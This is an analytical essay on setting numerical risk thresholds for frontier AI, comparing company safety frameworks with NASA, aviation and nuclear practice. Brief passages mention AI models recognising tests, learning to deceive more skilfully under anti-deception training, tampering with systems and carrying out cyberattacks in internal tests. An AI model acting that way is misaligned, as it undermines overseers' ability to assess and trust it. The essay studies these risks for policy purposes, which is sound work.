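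Honeycutt doubted that anyone understood what the calculated numbers meant. In NASA's models, meteoroids and orbital debris ranked as the greatest danger, although the damage that destroyed both lost Shuttles had occurred during launch. Yet NASA sets numerical limits for the programme. For the first two landings, the limit is a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew over the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*.

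Refusing to publish an estimate avoids false precision, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that people who can't avoid a choice must use rough, disputed probabilities from experts. Honeycutt's range of 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 was such an estimate, and the public learned more about the uncertainty from it than they would have from a single calculated figure.

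## Numbers in AI safety frameworks

NASA sets a maximum acceptable chance of losing a crew on its Moon missions, but AI developers mostly define their limits by what their models can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit.

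An AI safety framework can set its limit as a risk threshold, which states the maximum acceptable probability and severity of a harm, such as a yearly chance of a given number of deaths. More often the limit is a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do and stands in for the risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set capability thresholds and don't measure the risk itself. Besides the model's capabilities, harm depends on who is trying to cause it, what they attack and which other obstacles they face.

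### What the companies quantify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four main thresholds for the company's Claude models. One covers models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. The policy gives no figure for how much help is significant.

The threshold for automated AI research is more numerical. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which together equal a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double that pace would equal an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

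A doubling is hard to check because Anthropic has to compare the current pace with an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without AI's help. Judgments in 2026 differed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the next day it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner considers the two statements compatible, since the first is about a single model and the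 second about the company's future research.

The thresholds also change. In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current, the ninth version since September 2023. Anthropic had recently updated its thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anyone comparing two of its assessments has to check that both use the same definition, as with engine failures on the Shuttle.

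Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, expresses its main claims in words rather than numbers. One is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. (A misaligned model has goals that its developer did not intend.) According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company also raised its rating for a group of smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests. The risk estimate went up, but it is hard to tell how much from these words.

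OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. One way for a model to reach Critical for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in about four weeks, a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. The levels for weapons and cybersecurity are described without numbers.

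The same framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures give the severity part of a risk threshold, but OpenAI does not set a maximum probability for either level of harm.

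OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when its tests couldn't rule that out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that in August 2026 the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This practice is cautious, but it means a model can be treated as having crossed a threshold simply because the tests are weak. The tests can also miss real dangers, since models increasingly recognise when they're being tested.

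### What the EU code of practice asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025) published a safety framework template based mainly on the code's safety chapter. A company using the template identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and estimates when its models will reach higher risk tiers.

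To follow these steps, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation, where its methods are still at an early stage. It then compares each model with tiers it defined itself. The highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". At least in OpenAI's version, a company can follow the code's steps without publishing a maximum probability of harm.

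### Proposals for risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement let them define it by a model's capabilities instead of by risk estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should start by limiting the risk itself. A threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Koessler and colleagues leave both amounts blank, because the right level depends on the benefits of AI, the cost of safety measures and how to treat uncertainty. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to choose it.

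They do give limits from other industries, including the one-in-a-billion rule for aircraft and the limits in British nuclear regulation. The British limits treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

These limits are hard to apply to AI because it exposes far more people. If all 8 billion people faced a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from AI, an average of 800,000 would die each year. Even the "broadly acceptable" level would allow 8,000 deaths. How many catastrophes the aviation limit would allow depends on what replaces the flight-hour. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each used one for an hour a week, one catastrophe per billion hours of use would mean about 36 catastrophes a year. For one system running continuously,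 the same limit would mean one catastrophe in about 114,000 years.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk to accept, then model how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. The level of ability at which the estimated risk passed the limit would become the capability threshold. They prefer this to applying risk thresholds directly because AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and because a strict risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, much as Youngblood and Dezfuli feared for spacecraft. Still, a company that fixes a limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

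### From a scenario to a risk estimate

Murray and colleagues developed a six-step method for producing such estimates and tried it mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the whole field, by combining types of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
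3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much a model could help, such as its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation to get a range for the total risk.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. An attack has three stages, with success rates of 50%, 20% and 10%, so 1% of attempts succeed. If each success costs the victim $2 million, the 1,000 attempts cause $20 million of damage a year. Experts estimate that a model with a certain benchmark score would let each group make 30 attempts a year and would raise the success rates of the last two stages to 40% and 15%. By these estimates, 3% of 1,500 attempts would succeed, and the yearly damage would rise to $90 million.

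This use of experts is called expert elicitation, a structured way to get probabilities from specialists when data are scarce. Murray and colleagues use a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, compare them with the other experts' and revise them. Each expert gives a most likely value and a range. The simulation draws one value for each factor from these ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. If yearly damage exceeds $1 billion in 5% of the runs, the estimated probability of that much damage is 5%.

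The example multiplies six inputs, so its result is much less certain than any one of them. If each input were uncertain by a factor of two and the errors were independent, the result would be uncertain by a factor of about 5.5. If the experts erred in the same direction on all six, the result could be wrong by a factor of 64.

Murray and colleagues also describe a simpler method by Wisakanto and colleagues, who adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone then misuses it, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. Analysts can place the result in a broad band instead of a precise figure, which suits such uncertain inputs.

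Few people are expert in both AI and the field at risk, so Murray and colleagues are exploring language models as additional estimators, after comparing the models' answers with human experts' answers. There is also little data on harm from AI to check the results against. Even so, they prefer numbers to words because numbers are easier to prove wrong. If analysts predicted a tenfold rise in damage and damage did not rise, they would know to review their model.

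### The 2025 forecast of AI-enabled epidemics

The clearest early revision of an AI risk estimate concerns epidemics. According to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, between December 2024 and February 2025. The institute published the results in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems in lab experiments.

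Most participants expected AI to match a group of top virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it could already do so by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended and more than five years earlier than most participants had expected.

Replacing 0.3% with 1.5% gives a revision factor of 5, but experts gave the higher figure when the survey asked them to imagine AI passing the test in early 2026, not as a new estimate after seeing o3's score. The two figures are consistent only if experts thought such early success was unlikely. Someone who gave both median answers could have put its probability at no more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%, even if they saw no risk of an epidemic otherwise.

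After seeing o3's result, one expert could reasonably conclude that the danger had arrived early, while another could conclude that the test was a poorer guide to danger than it had seemed, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. The second expert would estimate the risk at below 1.5%. The forecast of when AI would pass the test was clearly wrong, but the size of the resulting change in risk is still uncertain.

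Waiting for an epidemic won't soon show whether the yearly risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, because the chance of ten years without one is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* separately estimates that help from AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is similar, but the estimate also depends on judgment about events that have hardly ever happened.

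The survey's estimates also show how a risk threshold could lead to a capability threshold. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If a government allowed AI to add at most 0.2 percentage points to the baseline of 0.3%, then by these estimates a model with that ability would exceed the limit without these measures but not with them.

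The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of broader risks in May and June 2026 and reported them in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If the yearly chance is constant, the experts' figure implies about 4% a year.

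The experts also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, their median estimate was 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans, it was 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100. The 2030 estimate is more than twelve times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, and forecasters in the virology survey had misjudged the speed of progress.

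### Limits on computing power

Some governments and researchers use the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations, as a stand-in for its risk. Developers can easily measure this number and forecast it before training begins, but it is only loosely related to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to decide which models need closer examination.

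Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe the training compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US policy at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes much lower thresholds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

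| Operations | Source of the limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI | Developers must declare the training and get approval |
| 10^23 | MIRI | Ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 | MIRI | Ban on training |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Extra duties for the developer |
| 10^26 | US AI Diffusion Framework | Extra requirements for "controlled models" |

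More models exceed a fixed limit as developers use more computing power. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's limit by the end of 2028. But better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, then in about two years developers could use 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 to train today.

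Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 suggest that this is already a serious problem. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes post-training, and calls the finding bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Even so, some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier when they came out, so a limit at that level would have missed them.

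The total computing power used to train a model is also becoming harder to define. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, initial training, or pretraining, once accounted for 90 to 99% of it. Developers now also use large amounts to generate training data and to train small models on the output of larger ones, and current rules often don't count this computing power.

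Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

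## What the record implies for AI risk thresholds

Unlike a limit on computing power, a risk threshold requires a developer to estimate harm. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor, writing in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk that remains after its safety measures. By the assessor's rough figures, well-run American refineries accept at most about a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a single death from any one hazard. If an AI developer stated that its models had less than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that killed more than 1,000 people, it would be meeting a far looser limit.

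### Two corrections to one number

To allow for unmodelled risk, NASA multiplies the calculated risk by one plus a margin ratio. For a calculated risk of 1 in 10,000, a ratio of 1 gives 1 in 5,000, a ratio of 4 gives 1 in 2,000, and the highest ratio, 9, gives 1 in 1,000. These adjusted risks may be too low for AI, because the ratios assume that similar systems have long operating records, and no AI developer has such a record.

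The formula from Ord and colleagues requires guessing both the chance that the developer's argument is flawed and the yearly risk if it is. The table shows the overall risk for several combinations of these guesses.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 910 |
| 10% | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 920 | 1 in 100 |
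| 30% | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33 |

The middle cell is a reasonable starting point. A 10% chance of a serious flaw is not a harsh assumption for a field much younger than physics, where Shlyakhter often found large errors. For the risk if the argument fails, one can use the survey in which experts estimated that AI as good as top virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic. That figure covers all developers, so one company's share would be smaller, but it excludes dangers other than epidemics.

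The formula can also lower the stated risk, if the flaw exaggerated the danger. With a 30% chance of a flaw and no risk if there is one, the overall risk is 1 in 14,000. That is lower than the stated risk by a factor of 1.4, the largest reduction possible at that chance of a flaw. The worst case in the table raises the stated risk by a factor of 300.

The two corrections also lead to different priorities. Suppose the developer adds safeguards that cut its calculated risk a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. With a margin ratio of 4, the total falls to 1 in 200,000. Under the formula, using the middle cell's guesses, it falls only from 1 in 920 to 1 in 1,000, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If outside reviewers instead found and fixed enough mistakes to halve the chance of a flaw, the total would fall to 1 in 1,700. To claim an overall risk below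 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to be more than 99% sure of its argument, even if the calculated risk were zero.

### What a clean record could confirm

By the rule of three, one developer would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to support its figure by counting. If the 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 pooled their records, they would still need 2,500 years. Even if all 12 had been operating since ChatGPT came out four years ago, their 48 company-years without a catastrophe would only rule out yearly risks above about 6%. This estimate is generous, since the models of 2022 could do much less harm than today's.

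Ten more years without a catastrophe at one developer would do little to show whether its yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long is 99.9% at the lower risk and still 90% at the higher.

Parts of the developer's argument are much easier to test. About 3,000 attempts without a failure would support a claim that a safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 attempts. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition in which people made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, so a claim like that could be refuted quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, suggests checking other inputs with controlled trials. For example, researchers already measure how much a model helps novice hackers, and analysts could compare the result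 with their experts' guesses.

### Early rockets or jet engines

The margin ratio the developer should use depends on which past technology AI resembles. In some ways, AI is like jet engines. Airlines count engine shutdowns, and developers can measure everyday errors and safeguard failures very precisely because hundreds of millions of people use AI every week. But analysts could estimate crash rates almost entirely from shutdown records, while developers can learn little from a count of safeguard failures about how often one would lead to 1,000 deaths.

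For catastrophes, AI is more like an early rocket, because it is a new technology that companies are developing under heavy time pressure. NASA's guidelines give such systems a ratio between about 2 and 9, and developers and their critics would disagree about where AI belongs in that range. Their choice would change the figure in the example only from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 1,000, a small range compared with the one in the table above.

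The comparison with rockets may even be too favourable to AI, because engineers made rockets safer by learning from each failure. AI developers can learn from small failures, but nobody wants them to learn from repeated catastrophes. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours of discovering a problem, which is impossible with a rocket in flight or a model that anyone can download.

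The 787's battery is another close parallel, because its failure rate was estimated from cells used in a different way. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for showing that a capability exists, but not for showing how likely its misuse is or how much damage would follow. A developer that estimates risk from benchmark scores is similarly relying on data from a different kind of use.

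*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the evidence about AI differs only in degree from what engineers had before Challenger, since they had no large statistical trials of the Shuttle either. This is true, but the difference is large, because the engineers could look up the results of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Traditional probabilistic risk assessment relies on dividing a system into parts with known failure rates. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can do this with a modern AI model. They liken the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Their version of the method therefore relies on structured judgment about how a model's abilities could lead to harm. It resembles the first, undocumented guesses about Shuttle boosters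 more than the 2009 Shuttle model, although assessors must write down their reasons.

AI systems also change within months. The FAA could combine years of data on one type of engine, but an AI developer may replace a model before collecting a year of data on it. The replacement may have better safeguards or more dangerous abilities, so the old estimate can be too high or too low for the new model. NASA's change of foam in the late 1990s shows that one modification can make a good estimate obsolete, and AI developers make many each year.

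Unlike earthquakes, attackers adapt to safeguards. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models describe a likely attack on a defender who never changes tactics. Such a model's estimate is too low if attackers find an undefended route, and too high if defenders use AI to repair their software faster than attackers can exploit it.

Most of these risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which usually makes them underestimate the risk. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. If an attack has three steps that each succeed 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds once in 1,000 attempts when the steps are independent, but it could succeed once in ten if the same capable attackers succeed at all three. Accounting for such links is laborious, because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs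 of inputs that might be related.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would usually make a risk estimate too low. MIRI's author separates evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as an emergency valve that has stuck open. A developer who trains a model until it passes a test for deception may only teach it to deceive more skilfully, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. Tests can also exaggerate danger, as the virology test may have done.

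Finally, there is no count of past AI catastrophes. Analysts can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues find that even near misses in AI are poorly documented, so errors in either direction can go uncorrected. Some workshop participants regarded many current models as lower bounds, because they cover only a few of the ways AI could cause harm. That is plausible, but pessimistic inputs can raise an estimate by more than missing scenarios lower it, as happened when the AEC's staff estimated how often a reactor's shutdown system would fail. As criminals come to use AI routinely, analysts will also find it harder to establish a baseline for how many attacks would have succeeded without it.

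### Arguments for and against stating a number

Koessler and colleagues argue that a common unit, such as expected deaths, would let a company compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. Companies that set a separate capability threshold for each danger may accept much more risk from one than from another without noticing. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would bring this benefit, but a limit adds a commitment to act on them. When experts can't agree on a likelihood, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using subjective probabilities to express the uncertainty.

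Someone also has to choose the limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, like the process that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, and reports that no major jurisdiction has yet set such rates for high-risk AI. AI regulators lack the accident rate that aviation regulators started from. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set his own limit during the Second World War, deciding to leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. His limit was about 33 times stricter than the developer's, but it applied to the end of all life rather than to 1,000 deaths.

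The most direct criticism of current practice is *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer that MIRI published as the writers' own view. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. They argue that a company whose framework leaves out a danger is in effect assuming that the danger is negligible.

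Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The company promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left unexamined posed a substantial risk, but it made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because it did not understand that ability well enough. They would accept the omission if the company had estimated that the risk was below some percentage, but they do not accept a lack of understanding as a reason. They are right, because a poorly understood danger should still count toward the total risk, with a more uncertain estimate.

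Collman and colleagues also want companies to include a figure for dangers nobody has thought of, even if it is a guess. They cite NASA as a model because it publishes its estimates and limits, although its managers declined to give a probability for Artemis II in 2026. They expect that honest figures would show further development to be reckless. A company that expects its number to be used this way has a strong reason to keep it private or make it low, so publication would probably have to be compulsory.

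*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining probabilities with fixed requirements. It examined nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found both in all five. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme goes further and certifies a hull only on evidence that inspectors can check, such as tests of materials, and not on probabilities, because nobody can verify them.

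Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the most severe AI risks, whose probability they say must be zero. They acknowledge that nobody can provide such guarantees for today's models, and call for research into provably safe AI systems. Even the Navy's evidence shows only that a submarine's hull withstands a given pressure, not that the submarine has zero chance of sinking. Until AI has an equivalent test, a fixed rule can ban building or releasing certain kinds of system, but it can't certify that a system is safe.

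A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support safety cases for AI but think researchers have borrowed only part of the method. Most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aviation, an engine's safety comes from the decisions engineers make during design. They build the safety case as they make those decisions and keep it up to date until the aircraft retires. Without that work, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

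Ziosi and colleagues doubt that even a good safety case suits a technology that changes so quickly, since it can't rule out unknown dangers and may reassure people too much. A probability estimate has the same limits. But it can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, where reviewers can see which assumptions it depends on.

### When a rough number is better than none

The history of reactor regulation suggests that quantifying a risk can be useful even when the number is wrong. The NRC rejected the overall risk figure from its 1975 study but kept the method. According to Touzet and colleagues, the method became more popular after Three Mile Island because the accident involved a chain of mechanical and human failures that had been hard to predict with older kinds of analysis.

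Regulators also kept their numerical limits. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the United States still limits the frequency of core damage and that France's limit, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, is ten times stricter. The FAA kept its limit after the 787 battery fires and the 737 MAX crashes. In both cases the mistakes were in the manufacturers' assumptions, which investigators could compare with the limit.

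Aviation and nuclear regulators never relied on numerical thresholds alone. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, and nuclear regulators require plants to survive a list of specified accidents. Both could inspect the equipment and count less serious failures. Their experience is good evidence for keeping a rough numerical threshold alongside other rules, but it provides little evidence about how an AI company would fare with a threshold and few other rules.

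Publishing a risk estimate can also do harm. If American blood banks had said they didn't know the risk of AIDS from transfusions, instead of putting it at one in a million, officials might have taken the disease's long incubation period more seriously.

Rasmussen's estimate was easier for others to challenge than the blood banks' figure. His team published its fault trees and failure rates, so the Lewis group could find the weak points within a few years. The blood banks gave no range and didn't explain what their figure left out. An AI developer's rough estimate is useful if outsiders can see how the developer reached it. Claiming a risk "below 1 in 10,000" without explanation would probably be worse than admitting that the risk is unknown.

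### Designing a threshold for revision

Developers and regulators can plan for the first risk estimate to be wrong. The EU's code of practice already requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and users who get round the safeguards. Companies often leave the margin out. Setting it before calculating the risk would make it harder to choose one that lets the model pass. The margin should also include a fixed amount for the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed. For example, a 10% chance of a flaw and a 1 in 100 risk if there is one add 1 in 1,000 to the total, however low the calculated risk is.

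The estimate should be a range, such as one of the bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend, each covering about a factor of ten. Jackson and colleagues would build several models on different assumptions and compare the results. Two models might give different figures for yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard prevents the most, much as the ammonia-plant teams largely agreed on the ranking of accidents. The upper end of the range matters most for deciding whether a system is within a limit. If the developer's range ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 330 and the limit was 1 in 1,000, nobody would know whether the system met it.

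Each estimate needs a date, the version of the model and safeguards it covers, and a list of its assumptions with the evidence for each. If a new model replaces the old one after three months, a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 means a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe over that period, and the rate doesn't apply to the new model. With a dated list, reviewers can later tell whether a revised figure reflects a change in the system or the correction of a mistake, a distinction that was hard to make for American reactors.

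Someone outside the company should then estimate the risk again, preferably without seeing the first result. Bailey's comparisons between laboratories suggest that if an outside team starts from the developer's figure, its own estimate will end up too close to it. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes block publication. They list possible remedies, including shared funding, auditors assigned in rotation by a regulator, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the total towards a convenient answer. If two independent teams' estimates differ by a factor of 100, the published range should be at least that wide.

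French nuclear operators must submit periodic safety reviews, especially when they modify a plant, but a fixed schedule for revising risk estimates may be too slow for AI. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally preferred to update an estimate when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. They also suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of safety problems from people who hesitate to give them directly to a regulator.

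Some triggers can be numerical. If an estimate is based on a safeguard failing once in 1,000 attempts, the developer should expect about ten failures in 10,000 independent test attempts. The chance of 20 or more would be about 0.3%, so the developer could commit in advance to redoing the estimate if that happened. The developer would have to count repeated uses of the same trick as one failure, since they aren't independent. Koessler and colleagues propose that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might then demand further tests or stop the release. The same rule could apply when a trigger invalidates the old estimate.
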